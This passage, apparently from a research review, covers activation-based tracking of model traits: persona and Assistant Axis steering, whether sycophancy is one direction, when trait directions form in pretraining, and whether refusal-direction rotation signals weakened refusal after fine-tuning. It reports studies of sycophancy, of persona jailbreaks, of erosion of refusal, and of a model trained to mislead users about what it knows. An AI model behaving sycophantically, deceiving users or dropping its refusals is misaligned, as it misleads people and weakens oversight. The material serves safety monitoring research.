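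Steering away from the assistant end made models more likely to claim a human past or an invented name, and at extreme strengths often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Steering toward that end reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks that assign the model a villainous persona. A gentler intervention leaves the activation h alone unless its projection on the unit vector v falls below a floor τ, and then raises it to the floor:

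h′ = h − min(h · v − τ, 0) v

This cut harmful answers to those jailbreaks by nearly 60% without a loss of performance on four capability benchmarks.

Lu and colleagues also followed the projection through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed near the assistant end when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness. The content of the user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next answer fell along the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that answer had moved from the previous one. Because the projection depends strongly on the latest message, comparing checkpoints along the axis requires the same prompts each time, as with refusal. Those prompts should include emotional and philosophical conversations, since a later checkpoint could stay near the assistant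 end on coding questions but move away from it more easily in other conversations.

Distance from the assistant is also only a rough guide to harm. When Lu and colleagues gave a model a role and then asked it a harmful question, the correlation between its position on the axis and its rate of harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounted for 15–27% of the variation. Answers near the assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. At the other end, the rate of harmful answers depended on the role. Demons gave more harmful answers than angels, though both were about equally far from the assistant.

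### Choices and tone

A judge who reads only text may reward a model for sounding a certain way. Sun and Zhang tested persona vectors in Qwen 2.5-7B using economic games, where the model has to make a choice.

Steering with the altruism vector changed the model's choices. In the Dictator Game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player, who has no say. It gave $15 on average without steering and $55 with three times the vector added. In another game, the model has already cost another player $100 and decides how much to pay them. Strong steering tripled the judge's altruism rating but raised the payment by only 50%.

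Steering towards forgiveness raised the judge's ratings of the model's words in every game, but in several games it made the model's choices less forgiving. After a betrayal in a trust game, for instance, the steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence through small, careful transfers of around $30, which the judge rated as very forgiving. The unsteered model was more likely to express sympathy for the other player's difficulties and mention the upside of investing.

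Subtracting a little of the altruism vector made the model slightly more selfish, but subtracting more made it offer more money in two of the games. Projections onto the vector were also similar with and without prompts that encouraged self-interest. Selfishness may therefore have its own direction, and a falling projection on altruism would be poor evidence that a model is becoming selfish. Sun and Zhang also built a vector for expecting altruism from others, which changed the model's predictions about other players more than the vector for its own altruism did. These results come from one small model in one-shot games, but they show that good scores from a judge can't establish that a vector controls the model's behavior.

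### Is sycophancy one trait?

Sycophancy covers giving way on facts, echoing opinions and flattering people. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared agreement with a user's false claim, agreement with a true claim, and praise for the user. They used arithmetic and simple factual questions that the model had already shown it could answer, so that wrong answers given out of ignorance would not be counted as sycophancy.

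In Qwen3-30B, the directions for true and false agreement were almost identical in early layers (cosine 0.99). The cosine fell to 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in later layers. The direction for praise had a cosine below 0.2 with both in all layers. On average across layers, steering along the false-agreement direction changed the rate of false agreement by 16.6 percentage points and no other behaviour by more than about one point. The pattern held in two other models, although praise steering had larger side effects in Llama 3.1 8B.

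Perpendicular directions can still share a component. Suppose a model represents agreement along a vector a and the falsity of its answer along a perpendicular vector f. False agreement then lies along a + f and true agreement along a − f, and the cosine between them is

(‖a‖² − ‖f‖²) / (‖a‖² + ‖f‖²)

This is close to 1 when f is short and zero when the two vectors are equally long. A fall from 0.99 to 0.07 would mean f had grown from 7% to 93% of the length of a. Sycophantic agreement could then be ordinary agreement combined with a representation of falsehood, with no mechanism of its own. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty. Either way, measuring agreement alone would not distinguish a model that had become more sycophantic from one whose users had become more accurate.

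Models also differ in how separately they represent different kinds of sycophancy. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied conversations in which a model first holds its ground on a fact or an opinion and the user then pushes back. The directions for caving in on facts and on opinions had a cosine of 0.84 in Gemma 3 12B but −0.11 in Llama 3.1 8B. Baez and colleagues also trained probes on one kind of sycophancy and tested them on the other. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a sycophantic answer above a non-sycophantic one, so guessing would give 0.5. The probes scored 0.87 and 0.91 in Gemma but only 0.61 and 0.70 in Llama, compared with more than 0.90 in Llama on the kind they were trained on.

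Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divided sycophancy by apparent motive into warmth, approval-seeking and avoidance of conflict. In Gemma 2, a linear probe distinguished the three perfectly from layer 14 onward, while a classifier given only the answers was right 57.8% of the time. However, each motive had its own system prompt, and the probe could have detected traces of those prompts. When Jain and colleagues replaced the prompts with situations that create the same pressures, new probes were still 96.7% accurate, but they could have detected differences in the situations' content. Adding the directions for warmth or approval-seeking to a neutral run reproduced most of the corresponding change in behaviour, whereas removing them from a sycophantic run changed less than 7%. They attribute this to redundancy and to a dominant direction that all three motives share.

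Sycophancy seems to divide more by kind than by subject. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on sycophantic legal advice and found about the same rate of sycophancy on finance, security and sport. Unsafe advice carried over less completely. This evidence comes from behaviour and involves no directions.

A single coarse vector can steer sycophancy even if sycophancy is several things. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that a difference in means computed from mixed examples overlaps with each component, so adding it moves all of them. This is a problem for tracking sycophancy, because a reading along the coarse vector adds the components together. Flattery could fall while agreement with falsehoods rises, leaving the total unchanged.

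The judge's ratings affect which component of sycophancy a vector captures most. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) used answers at seven levels of sycophancy and had a model score each on several attributes from 0 to 4. Overt measures such as flattery rose by about 0.83 per level. Conformity to the user's beliefs rose by only 0.15 per level, and was lower at the two most sycophantic levels than in the middle. A vector built from the most sycophantic answers would therefore probably reflect flattery more than false agreement, though false agreement is arguably more dangerous.

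The general label "sycophancy" can still be meaningful. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people's ratings of chatbot conversations separated into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement, but the three shared an overall construct.

### What steering leaves undetermined

Because the method picks its vector by how well it steers, it matters whether other vectors would have steered equally well. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove that many would, as long as the steering is weak enough for outputs to respond roughly linearly. If J is the matrix that converts a small change in activations into a change in outputs, and v₀ is a direction with Jv₀ = 0, then

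J(v + v₀) = Jv

so v and v + v₀ steer identically. They can still give different readings, since

h · (v + v₀) = h · v + h · v₀

and the last term can change during training without affecting behaviour through that layer. For example, suppose only the first of two numbers affects the output. Steering with (1, 0) or (1, 1) has the same effect. But if training moves an activation from (2, 0) to (2, 3), the dot product with (1, 0) stays at 2 and the dot product with (1, 1) rises from 2 to 5. A steering test can't show which of the two vectors to track.

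Their experiments are harder to interpret than the proof. For five traits in two models, they compared the difference-in-means vector with the main direction of variation in the same activations. The cosine similarity between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet steering with either gave nearly the same trait scores. The scores would also be similar if neither vector changed them much, and comparing the vectors only with each other doesn't rule this out.

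The choice of layer also adds uncertainty. Steering most often worked best at layer 20 in Zeng and colleagues' Qwen model and at layer 15 in gpt-oss. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, the kinds of sycophancy were easiest to tell apart at layer 18, but removing their directions had the largest effect several layers later. The best layer for reading a trait may therefore not be the best for testing whether the model uses it.

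The overlap between trait directions also varies. Lambert reports that in *PERSONA*, vectors for different Big Five traits were nearly perpendicular, while opposite poles such as outgoing and solitary had a cosine of −0.84. But the vectors for nervous and careless were positively related, perhaps because text about anxious people often describes them as distracted.

Because trait directions overlap, adding one can change another trait more than the intended one. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on answers full of hallucinations while adding the hallucination vector, which was meant to keep the models from learning to hallucinate. At the highest strength, the models still hallucinated in at least 70% of answers, but they complied with far fewer harmful requests. On one benchmark, compliance fell from 61%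 to 22% in Llama 3.1 8B, from 72% to 4% in Qwen2.5 7B and from 91% to 6% in Qwen2.5 14B. Most of this drop came at strengths where the models still hallucinated in more than 96% of answers. The same procedure with sycophancy changed safety less, and safety improved on some benchmarks but worsened on others.

Tang and colleagues suggest that the hallucination data had weakened refusal and that adding the vector mostly counteracted this. They did not repeat the fine-tuning with a random vector, so adding any large vector during training might produce some of the effect. If the overlap is real, a projection on the hallucination vector could change during fine-tuning because the model's tendency to refuse had changed, even if its tendency to hallucinate had not.

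## When do trait directions form, and do they last?

Trait directions are useful for tracking only if they exist while a model is still in training and keep their meaning afterwards. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested both conditions in OLMo-3 7B, whose developers released checkpoints from throughout pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They extracted persona vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour at 17 checkpoints, from 4.2 billion tokens to about 6.1 trillion. By 12.6 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the way through pretraining, they had vectors for three of the four traits that steered the model. The vectors then changed a good deal, and the early ones vary widely in how well they steer the finished chat model.

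### Extracting vectors from a base model

A base model, which has only been pretrained, continues text and doesn't reliably follow system prompts. Moskvoretskii and colleagues therefore described a character called Alex, who wants either to cause harm or to help people. They turned each question into the start of a sentence, such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet", and had the model finish it. They kept the continuations that a judge scored above 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence.

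This filter partly determines when a vector first appears. At 4.2 billion tokens, the model's text was incoherent. At 8.4 billion, it could write coherently about an evil Alex, but too few of the continuations were evil. A direction that the method could not find may already have existed at that point, so the 0.2% figure is an upper bound on when these directions formed.

The researchers tested each vector by scaling it to the average length of the activations, adding it to them on 20 neutral prompts, and measuring the change in the judge's score. After 21 billion tokens of training, for example, the model steered toward evil wrote of Alex's business competitors that "the only way to get rid of them is to kill them".

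Humour developed later than the other traits. Its first vector, at 21 billion tokens, had no significant effect, and even at the end of pretraining, steering added only about 5 points. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that humour takes skills the model was still acquiring, while evil is common and simple in online text. Four traits are too few to test that explanation.

### How far the directions rotate

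The earliest vectors had a cosine of about 0.3 with the vectors for the same traits at the end of pretraining, which is far from chance but still an angle of about 73 degrees. The cosine then rose steadily. Neighbouring checkpoints had similar vectors throughout, and most of the rotation happened early. Comparing neighbouring checkpoints understates how much the rotation slowed, because the first checkpoints are about 4 billion tokens apart and some later ones are nearly 3 trillion apart.

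The direction rotated gradually, but its measured effect on behaviour changed much less smoothly. Steering each checkpoint with its own sycophancy vector raised the score by 7 points at 210 billion tokens, 42 at 415 billion, 22 at 1.2 trillion, 14 at 3 trillion and 30 at 5.9 trillion. Some of this variation is probably noise, since each vector comes from at most 100 continuations per side and the test uses only 20 prompts.

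The rotation is hard to interpret because each checkpoint's vector comes from text that the checkpoint wrote. If the model starts to write about a different sort of evil, the vector can change even if the model represents each sort as before. Moskvoretskii and colleagues checked for this by sorting the evil continuations into four types: harm as a means to an end, harm in response to a wounded ego, harm justified by ideals, and sadism. Harm as a means to an end dominated, and harm driven by wounded egos or ideals was rare throughout. Sadism became more common early in pretraining. In the sycophantic continuations, Alex became less likely to sidestep a problematic view.

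The extracted direction also depends on the format of the text. At the final pretraining checkpoint, the researchers extracted evil vectors from character descriptions, dialogues and stories. All three steered the model, but the cosine between any two was below 0.5. A low cosine between checkpoints could therefore come partly from a change in what the model writes.

Running the same text through both models removes this problem. Lu and colleagues did this with the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 27B, using role-playing answers written by the chat model. The main directions along which characters differ were nearly identical in the two models. This is strong evidence that these directions persist through post-training, the phase that turns a base model into an assistant. It doesn't show whether they already existed early in pretraining.

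### Using early vectors on later models

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also added vectors from pretraining to the finished chat model, OLMo-3 7B Instruct. This tests whether that model still responds to the old direction, regardless of its cosine similarity to the new one. The table gives the change in the judge's score, in points out of 100.

| Trait | First vector, on its own checkpoint | First vector, on the chat model | Final pretraining vector, on the chat model |
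|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | +9.7 | +0.1 | +11.3 |
| Sycophancy | +12.1 | +4.7 | +7.1 |
| Impoliteness | +16.9 | +0.8 | +9.6 |
| Humour | +1.2 | +0.2 | +1.2 |

They conclude that the same direction persists through all stages of training. The evidence for sycophancy fits that conclusion fairly well. The earliest evil vector has a statistically significant effect on the chat model, but at a tenth of a point, the effect is too small to be useful in practice. Impoliteness vectors had no significant effect on the chat model until about 3 trillion tokens, halfway through pretraining.

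Some weakening is expected, because a vector with a cosine of 0.3 to the final direction applies only 30% of its magnitude along that direction. The chat model might also be harder to steer toward evil in general, but the final pretraining vector still moved it by 11 points, so this can't fully explain the weakening.

The researchers repeated the study on Apertus-8B and could again extract vectors from the first available checkpoint, which comes 1.4% of the way through pretraining. Evil vectors from the first eight checkpoints, up to 2.1 trillion tokens, raised the evil score of their own checkpoints by 11 to 44 points. On the final base model, the same vectors at the same strength raised it by only 2 to 7 points, and just one of these effects was statistically significant. Post-training can't have caused this loss, because the final base model hadn't been through it. Sycophancy vectors from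 the same checkpoints lasted much better, raising the final base model's sycophancy score by 15 to 19 points.

Evil vectors from most of pretraining had very little effect on the chat version of Apertus. Even the final pretraining vector added only 4.5 points, so much of this is probably because the chat model is hard to steer toward evil. The sycophancy results were erratic. A vector from 1.7 trillion tokens raised the chat model's score by 31 points, the next one by 0.2 and the one after that by 17. The chat model and the steering strength were the same each time, so the variation must have come from the vectors.

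### Evidence for a late and sudden onset

*How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a very different pattern for emotions in another model, CrystalCoder. Steering toward anger had no noticeable effect until about 68% of the way through pretraining, and then the effect rose sharply. Well before that, the model could already express anger when prompted. Steering toward fear began to work at about the same time, while steering toward sadness, surprise and disgust began to work later and its effect remained weak.

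The two studies differ in ways that could explain much of the conflict. She and colleagues briefly fine-tuned every checkpoint on dialogue and derived their directions from short scenarios the model read rather than text it wrote. They also added a push of the same absolute size at every checkpoint. If activations change in length during pretraining, the same push can be too weak at one checkpoint and strong enough at another, which could look like a sudden onset.

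That objection doesn't explain all their evidence. The directions' cosine similarity between checkpoints dropped suddenly at around the time steering began to work, and cosine similarity doesn't depend on the length of the activations. The drop could still come from the extraction method, which takes the first principal component. When the activations vary by similar amounts along two directions, a small change can switch which one comes first. This can't happen with a difference in means. Running both methods on the same checkpoints would be worthwhile, because the case for early and gradual formation currently depends on two models and four traits.

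### The persona selection model

If many traits have directions before post-training starts, post-training may work mainly by choosing among them. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) develops this idea into a general account of AI assistants. In this account, a base model has to learn to simulate the people and characters who produce text, including their goals and personalities, to predict that text well. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. Marks and colleagues stress that others proposed the idea first.

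The account also predicts how training will generalise. To predict the effect of training a model to give answer y to prompt x, one asks what sort of character would give that answer. In its strictest form, fine-tuning resembles Bayesian updating over characters:

P(character | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, character) × P(character | x)

Marks and colleagues explain why fine-tuning on narrow bad data can make a model misbehave broadly. In their account, training on an answer gives more weight to the characters who would probably have given it and less to the others.

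Several findings support the account. Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually work on its post-trained version too, so the two models share most of their features. Lu and colleagues found that the Assistant Axis also exists in base models, where it favours helpful human types such as consultants and coaches. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that probes detect emotion equally well in base and instruction-tuned models, although post-training rearranges the geometry.

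Marks and colleagues also list evidence against the strict version of the theory. Some features, including some related to refusal, exist only in post-trained models. These made up less than 1% of the total in one comparison, but they may matter more than their number suggests. They may also be harder to find with current methods, which would bias the evidence in favour of the theory. Post-training could therefore contribute more to the structure of refusal directions than to that of directions for evil or sycophancy.

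Post-training also changed how Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicts text outside the Assistant's turns. Marks and colleagues had the model continue a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a task the model likes and one it dislikes. In one example, it gave an 88% probability to the outcome that led to the task it likes and 1% to the other. The base model typically gave about 50% to each.

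It is unclear how much of an assistant's behaviour its character explains. At one extreme, the model may be like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. At the other, it may be an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons. In between, post-training might create a simple mechanism that switches between characters. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate a character who lies, or to switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. In the second case, the model would mislead users without simulating a dishonest character, so its activations might not shift along a direction for dishonesty.

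### A lasting direction and a changing strength

The persona selection model makes it more plausible that trait directions last, but it doesn't imply that character changes slowly. If a language model has already learned the characters, it needs less training for one of them to become dominant.

The updating rule shows how fast this could happen. Suppose a malicious character starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 against a helpful one, and each training example is twice as likely to come from the malicious character. After n examples, the odds are 2ⁿ to 1,000. The malicious character has a probability of 3% after five examples, 51% after ten and 97% after fifteen. Real fine-tuning isn't exact Bayesian updating, and Marks and colleagues think this version of the theory is probably too strong. Still, the example shows that the character a model plays could change quickly even if the set of characters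 stays fixed. The logarithm of the odds rises by the same amount with every example, so a projection that followed the log odds would give early warning, while one that followed the probability would not. The theory doesn't specify which of these a projection follows.

OLMo-3's post-training shows how much a model's response to a fixed direction can change in one stage. Its three stages are supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered the model after each stage, both with a vector extracted at that stage and with the final vector from pretraining.

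| Trait | Stage's own vector: SFT / DPO / final | Final pretraining vector: SFT / DPO / final |
|---|---|---|
| Evil | +32 / +17 / +19 | +24 / +13 / +11 |
| Sycophancy | +42 / +26 / +20 | +10 / +8 / +7 |
| Impoliteness | +3 / +18 / +21 | +20 / +10 / +10 |
| Humour | +23 / +11 / +9 | +6 / +3 / +1 |

For evil, DPO roughly halved the effect of steering with either kind of vector, while the last stage changed little. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and post-training adjusts how strongly it is expressed, with most of the suppression at DPO. For sycophancy, support for this conclusion depends on which vector is used, since the effect of the pretraining vector fell only from 10 to 8 points. Their finding that SFT suppresses impoliteness is also doubtful. The vector extracted after SFT had little effect, but the pretraining vector added 20 points, though at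 a different layer and with stronger steering. SFT may have made a good vector for impoliteness harder to extract without making the model much harder to steer toward it.

These figures measure how the model responds to steering, rather than its position along the direction without steering. That position can change without any training. Lu and colleagues found that models move along the Assistant Axis within a single conversation, and concluded that post-training ties a model only loosely to its usual region.

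The volume comparison also fits DPO better than SFT. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a detail in a persona prompt, such as a person's tolerance for risk, shifts a model's choice between two answers. They then tested whether multiplying all these shifts by one number could predict the effect of training. Compared with assuming no change, this left 22–31% of the error for DPO and 63–97% for SFT. In OLMo-3, SFT strengthened most of the effects but weakened those of gender. The experiment concerns people whom a model imitates and didn't measure directions, but it suggests that SFT changes the balance between traits as well as their overall strength.

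Training can also change what a direction does. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, computed a direction from passages about pleasant and unpleasant states. They applied it while a model processed text about one of two meaningless "zones", then stopped applying it and asked the model to choose a zone. In most of the chat models they tested, applying the direction affected the choice even when the visible text was identical. In OLMo-2 32B, this effect was almost absent in the base model, small after SFT, and emerged mainly during DPO. Finding the direction in the base model would therefore have given little reason to expect it to influence choices later.

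Behaviour can also lag behind what a model learns in pretraining. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes models whose pretraining data included material meant to instil a desired persona from the first token. At the end of pretraining, such a model scored 52.1% on a test of the intended values, compared with 49.3% for an ordinary one, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the gap appeared only after post-training, so tests of the base models gave little sign of how much they would later differ.

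## Does the refusal direction show when refusal weakens?

Fine-tuning often makes a chat model more willing to carry out harmful requests, even when the training data are harmless. The refusal direction usually rotates at the same time, and harmful and harmless requests become harder to tell apart along it. But training a model to refuse more can rotate the direction just as far, so rotation alone doesn't show whether refusal has become weaker or stronger.

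Part of the difficulty is that "the direction changed" can mean several things. Let r₀ be the difference in means in the original model and rₜ the one in a later checkpoint, with d₀ and dₜ as their unit directions. Researchers have measured four quantities:

| Quantity | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | d₀ · dₜ | Cosine between the old direction and the new one |
| Magnitude | ‖rₜ‖ | Distance between the average harmful and harmless activations |
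| Projection | h · d₀ | Position of the later model's activations along the old direction |
| Causal effect | 1 − (refusal rate after ablating dₜ) / (refusal rate before) | Share of refusals that depend on the new direction |

### Gradual rotation in ordinary fine-tuning

The best evidence that the refusal direction tracks weakening refusal comes from Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B on 6,659 reasoning problems and 10,000 samples of general dialogue for ten epochs (passes through the data). At several checkpoints, they re-extracted the refusal direction in every layer and compared it with the original. In all three models, the direction kept rotating throughout training and rotated fastest in the first epoch. The rotation tended to be larger in deeper layers of the Llama models and was largest in the middle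 layers of Qwen2.

Du and colleagues suggest that the early rotation is steep because the training loss starts high and produces large updates. The first epoch covers more than 16,000 examples, so a measurement at its end can't show whether the change during the epoch was gradual.

To test whether this movement contributes to the loss of safety, they added a penalty to the training objective. Before training, they record the projection of every token in the training answers onto the refusal direction, at every layer. During training, they penalise any departure from those values:

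L = L_task + α Σ |hₜ · d₀ − h₀ · d₀|

The sum runs over layers and answer tokens, and α sets the penalty's strength. If a token's projection starts at 3, moving it to either 1 or 5 adds 2α to the penalty. Because the penalty discourages movement either way along the direction, it doesn't push the model toward refusing. Movement perpendicular to the direction isn't penalized.

The table shows the harmful-compliance rate, averaged over two sets of direct requests and four kinds of jailbreak. Any answer without a stock refusal phrase counts as compliance. The last column shows results from training with a penalty about ten times as strong, applied at the start and then removed.

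| Model | Before fine-tuning | No penalty | Light penalty throughout | Strong penalty early on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1% | 61.2% | 28.8% | 20.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.7% | 71.3% | 62.7% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.9% | 69.1% | 36.3% | 33.5% |

Accuracy on the reasoning task stayed within a point of ordinary fine-tuning. The penalty also reduced the rotation, and keeping a weak version of it after the early phase brought little further benefit. When 1,000 safety examples were added to the data as well, harmful compliance fell to between 9% and 18%. On Llama 2, it fell to 35% with the safety examples alone and to 13% with both the examples and the penalty.

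These results suggest that movement along the direction helps cause the loss of refusal. But a penalty applied to every layer and token might protect safety simply by making the model change less. A penalty of the same strength along a random direction would test this, but Du and colleagues don't report one. The light penalty also did little to protect safety in Llama 3.

### Leaving the region, or moving it

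A model could stop refusing because harmful requests no longer produce activations in the region associated with refusal. Alternatively, the region itself could move. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, measured both. They described refusal in the original model with k perpendicular directions, the columns of a matrix B₀. For the first kind of change, they projected the later model's activations onto the original directions and took the length of the result:

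z = B₀ᵀ h, with length ‖z‖

For the second, they extracted a new set of directions Bₜ from the later model and measured how far it had turned:

drift = 1 − (1/k) ‖B₀ᵀ Bₜ‖∗

The last term is the nuclear norm, which here is the sum of the cosines of the angles between the two sets. With only one direction, drift is 1 minus the absolute value of the cosine, the same measure of rotation that Du and colleagues used. Their penalty, however, acts on the first kind of change.

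Suppose that, in two dimensions, harmless requests are at (0, 0) and harmful ones are at (4, 0), so the refusal direction is (1, 0). If training moves harmful requests to (1, 0), their projection falls from 4 to 1, but the direction extracted afterwards is still (1, 0) and the drift is zero. If training moves them to (0, 4) instead, their projection on the old direction falls to zero, the new direction is (0, 1), and the drift is 1. The model may still refuse just as often in the second case if its later layers have learned to respond to the second coordinate. A fall in the projection can therefore mean that the separation shrank or that it moved to a new direction, and the direction has to be extracted again to tell which.

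Asif and Amiri fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on only ten synthetic harmful examples. As training progressed, harmful requests projected less onto the original refusal directions, and the directions themselves drifted. Harmful compliance rose along with these changes, reaching 69% to 75% on three benchmarks. A growing share of each update also fell inside the original refusal subspace, so training was acting on refusal directly.

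The geometry and behaviour match closely here, but the conditions made a match likely. The examples were chosen to break refusal, and any two quantities that move steadily during a single training run will appear to track each other.

Asif and Amiri then tested their own method, which freezes the model's weights, learns small edits to its activations, and penalizes any part of an edit that lies in the refusal subspace. After the same ten examples, harmful compliance was at most 2% in Llama and 3% in Gemma 2 9B. Edits of the same kind without the penalty quickly damaged refusal, so freezing the weights does not explain the low compliance. However, Llama's accuracy on grade-school mathematics was lower with this method than after LoRA, at 67% compared with 76%.

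The safety figures also conflict. On one benchmark, Llama refused 99% of harmful requests, yet 21% of its answers received a top or near-top score for harmfulness. Some answers may have opened with a refusal and then complied. If so, the penalty was better at preserving refusal phrases than at preventing harmful answers.

### Equal rotation, opposite behaviour

In all these experiments, fine-tuning made the models less safe. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, also studied training that makes a model refuse more, and there rotation was no longer linked to behaviour.

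They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with LoRA on three tasks in turn: writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples. In some runs they mixed in 500 safety examples, made up of 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 alarming but harmless requests with helpful answers. The model could learn from these in two ways:

L = L_task + β L_examples + α L_match

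The β term trains the model to give the supplied answers. The α term trains it to match the original model's output scores on the same text. Plain fine-tuning sets both α and β to zero.

The values in the table are averages for the final models over three task orders. Harmful compliance is the share of 240 harmful requests that the model carried out. The last column shows the causal effect of each model's own direction, measured on 60 other harmful requests.

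| Model and training | Cosine with original direction | Magnitude | Harmful compliance | Refusals removed by ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 1.000 | 2.89 | 52.1% | 42% |
| Mistral, plain | 0.737 | 2.08 | 69.6% | −29% |
| Mistral, refusal examples | 0.718 | 2.44 | 1.0% | 19% |
| Mistral, output matching | 0.976 | 2.92 | 46.7% | 32% |
| Mistral, both | 0.960 | 2.85 | 7.1% | 30% |
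| Llama, original | 1.000 | 2.77 | 5.8% | 69% |
| Llama, plain | 0.891 | 2.43 | 38.3% | 65% |
| Llama, refusal examples | 0.827 | 2.51 | 1.2% | 6% |
| Llama, output matching | 0.995 | 2.79 | 4.9% | 71% |
| Llama, both | 0.992 | 2.76 | 1.4% | 54% |

In Mistral, the size of the direction's rotation was a poor guide to harmful compliance. Plain fine-tuning rotated the direction by about 43 degrees and training on refusal examples rotated it by about 44, but the first model carried out 70% of harmful requests and the second carried out 1%. Output matching left the direction almost unchanged, and most of Mistral's original harmful compliance remained. Adding the refusal examples to output matching barely changed the cosine but cut harmful compliance from 47% to 7%.

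Magnitude is a slightly better sign of weakened refusal, because it fell more under plain fine-tuning than under training on refusal examples. But it fell in both cases, so a drop in magnitude doesn't mean that the model refuses less.

### Why the geometry can mislead

The cosine measures how far a direction has turned from the original, but not which way it turned. Two directions that are 43 and 44 degrees from the original can be as much as 87 degrees apart, which is nearly perpendicular. Plain fine-tuning and training on refusals could therefore have produced almost unrelated directions with similar cosines.

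The difference in means also discards anything that harmful and harmless requests have in common. If training adds the same vector v to both averages, it cancels:

(m₊ + v) − (m₋ + v) = m₊ − m₋

Suppose a model refuses whenever the projection exceeds 2, with harmful requests at 4 and harmless ones at 0. If training lowers both by 3, to 1 and −3, the model answers everything. If training raises both by 3, to 7 and 3, the model refuses everything. The extracted vector has the same direction and length in all three cases.

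The behaviour of the Mistral models fits this account. The original model refused 13% of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. Plain fine-tuning reduced this to 4%, while training on refusal examples raised it to 66%. Each kind of training therefore raised or lowered refusal of harmful and harmless requests together. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado report only the contrast between the two groups, not the average position of each, so it is untested whether the activations for both groups also shifted together.

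Later layers can also cause a mismatch, because all the readings come from one layer and training can change how the layers after it respond to the same activation.

Ablation shows that a model can also come to refuse without relying much on its refusal direction. In Llama, removing each model's own direction eliminated 71% of refusals in the output-matched model but only 6% in the refusal-trained model, where the effect had already dropped to 3% after the first task. The refusal-trained model's direction still separated harmful from harmless prompts, so it would have looked intact to anyone measuring it, even though the model no longer relied on it much. The pattern held over three random seeds for one task order. Gemma 2 9B showed a similar but smaller gap, with 59% of refusals eliminated in the output-matched model and 15% in the refusal-trained model.

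Refusal in the retrained Llama may now depend on another direction or a different layer. This is plausible because Wollschläger and colleagues found that several directions can control refusal independently, but Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not search for a replacement.

The causal effect of the refusal direction also does not measure how often a model refuses. In Llama, plain fine-tuning raised harmful compliance from 6% to 38%, while the causal effect fell only from 69% to 65%. The model refused less often, but its remaining refusals worked as before.

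The Mistral ablations deserve less weight. Even in the original model, ablation removed under half of the refusals, perhaps because the researchers used a fixed middle layer instead of searching for the most effective one. The negative value after plain fine-tuning means refusal rose slightly when they removed the direction. That model refused only 15% of the 60 requests before ablation, so the change amounts to about three requests.

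### The order of training

How much refusal a dataset erodes depends on what the model learned before it. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado ran plain fine-tuning in all six possible orders. Llama's harmful-compliance rate, which began at 5.8%, changed as follows:

| Order of tasks | After first | After second | After third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, summaries, questions | 30.4% | 30.4% | 43.3% |
| Summaries, code, questions | 28.7% | 30.4% | 52.1% |
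| Code, questions, summaries | 30.4% | 34.6% | 33.8% |
| Summaries, questions, code | 28.7% | 38.8% | 24.6% |
| Questions, summaries, code | 10.4% | 22.1% | 19.6% |
| Questions, code, summaries | 10.4% | 22.1% | 27.9% |

After every model had trained on the same 15,000 examples (the final column), harmful compliance averaged about 24% when the question-answering data came first and 48% when it came last. The gap is larger when compliance is measured right after the question-answering data, at 10.4% when that data came first and a mean of 47.7% when it came last. This second comparison exaggerates the effect of order, because the models that saw the question-answering data last had trained on three times as much data by then.

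Later training sometimes partly reversed the erosion. Training on code last lowered Llama's harmful compliance rate from 38.8% to 24.6% in one task order and Mistral's from 72.9% to 57.9% in another, but no order brought either model back to its starting rate. Refusal also weakened when the task stayed the same. Training on three batches of code in a row raised harmful compliance by 17.5 points in Mistral and 22.9 in Llama.

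A developer therefore can't infer a model's current state by adding up the known effects of its training datasets, which is a reason to measure that state directly after each stage. Even that may be too infrequent, since a single stage of harmless code data took Llama from 6% to 30%.

### Public fine-tunes

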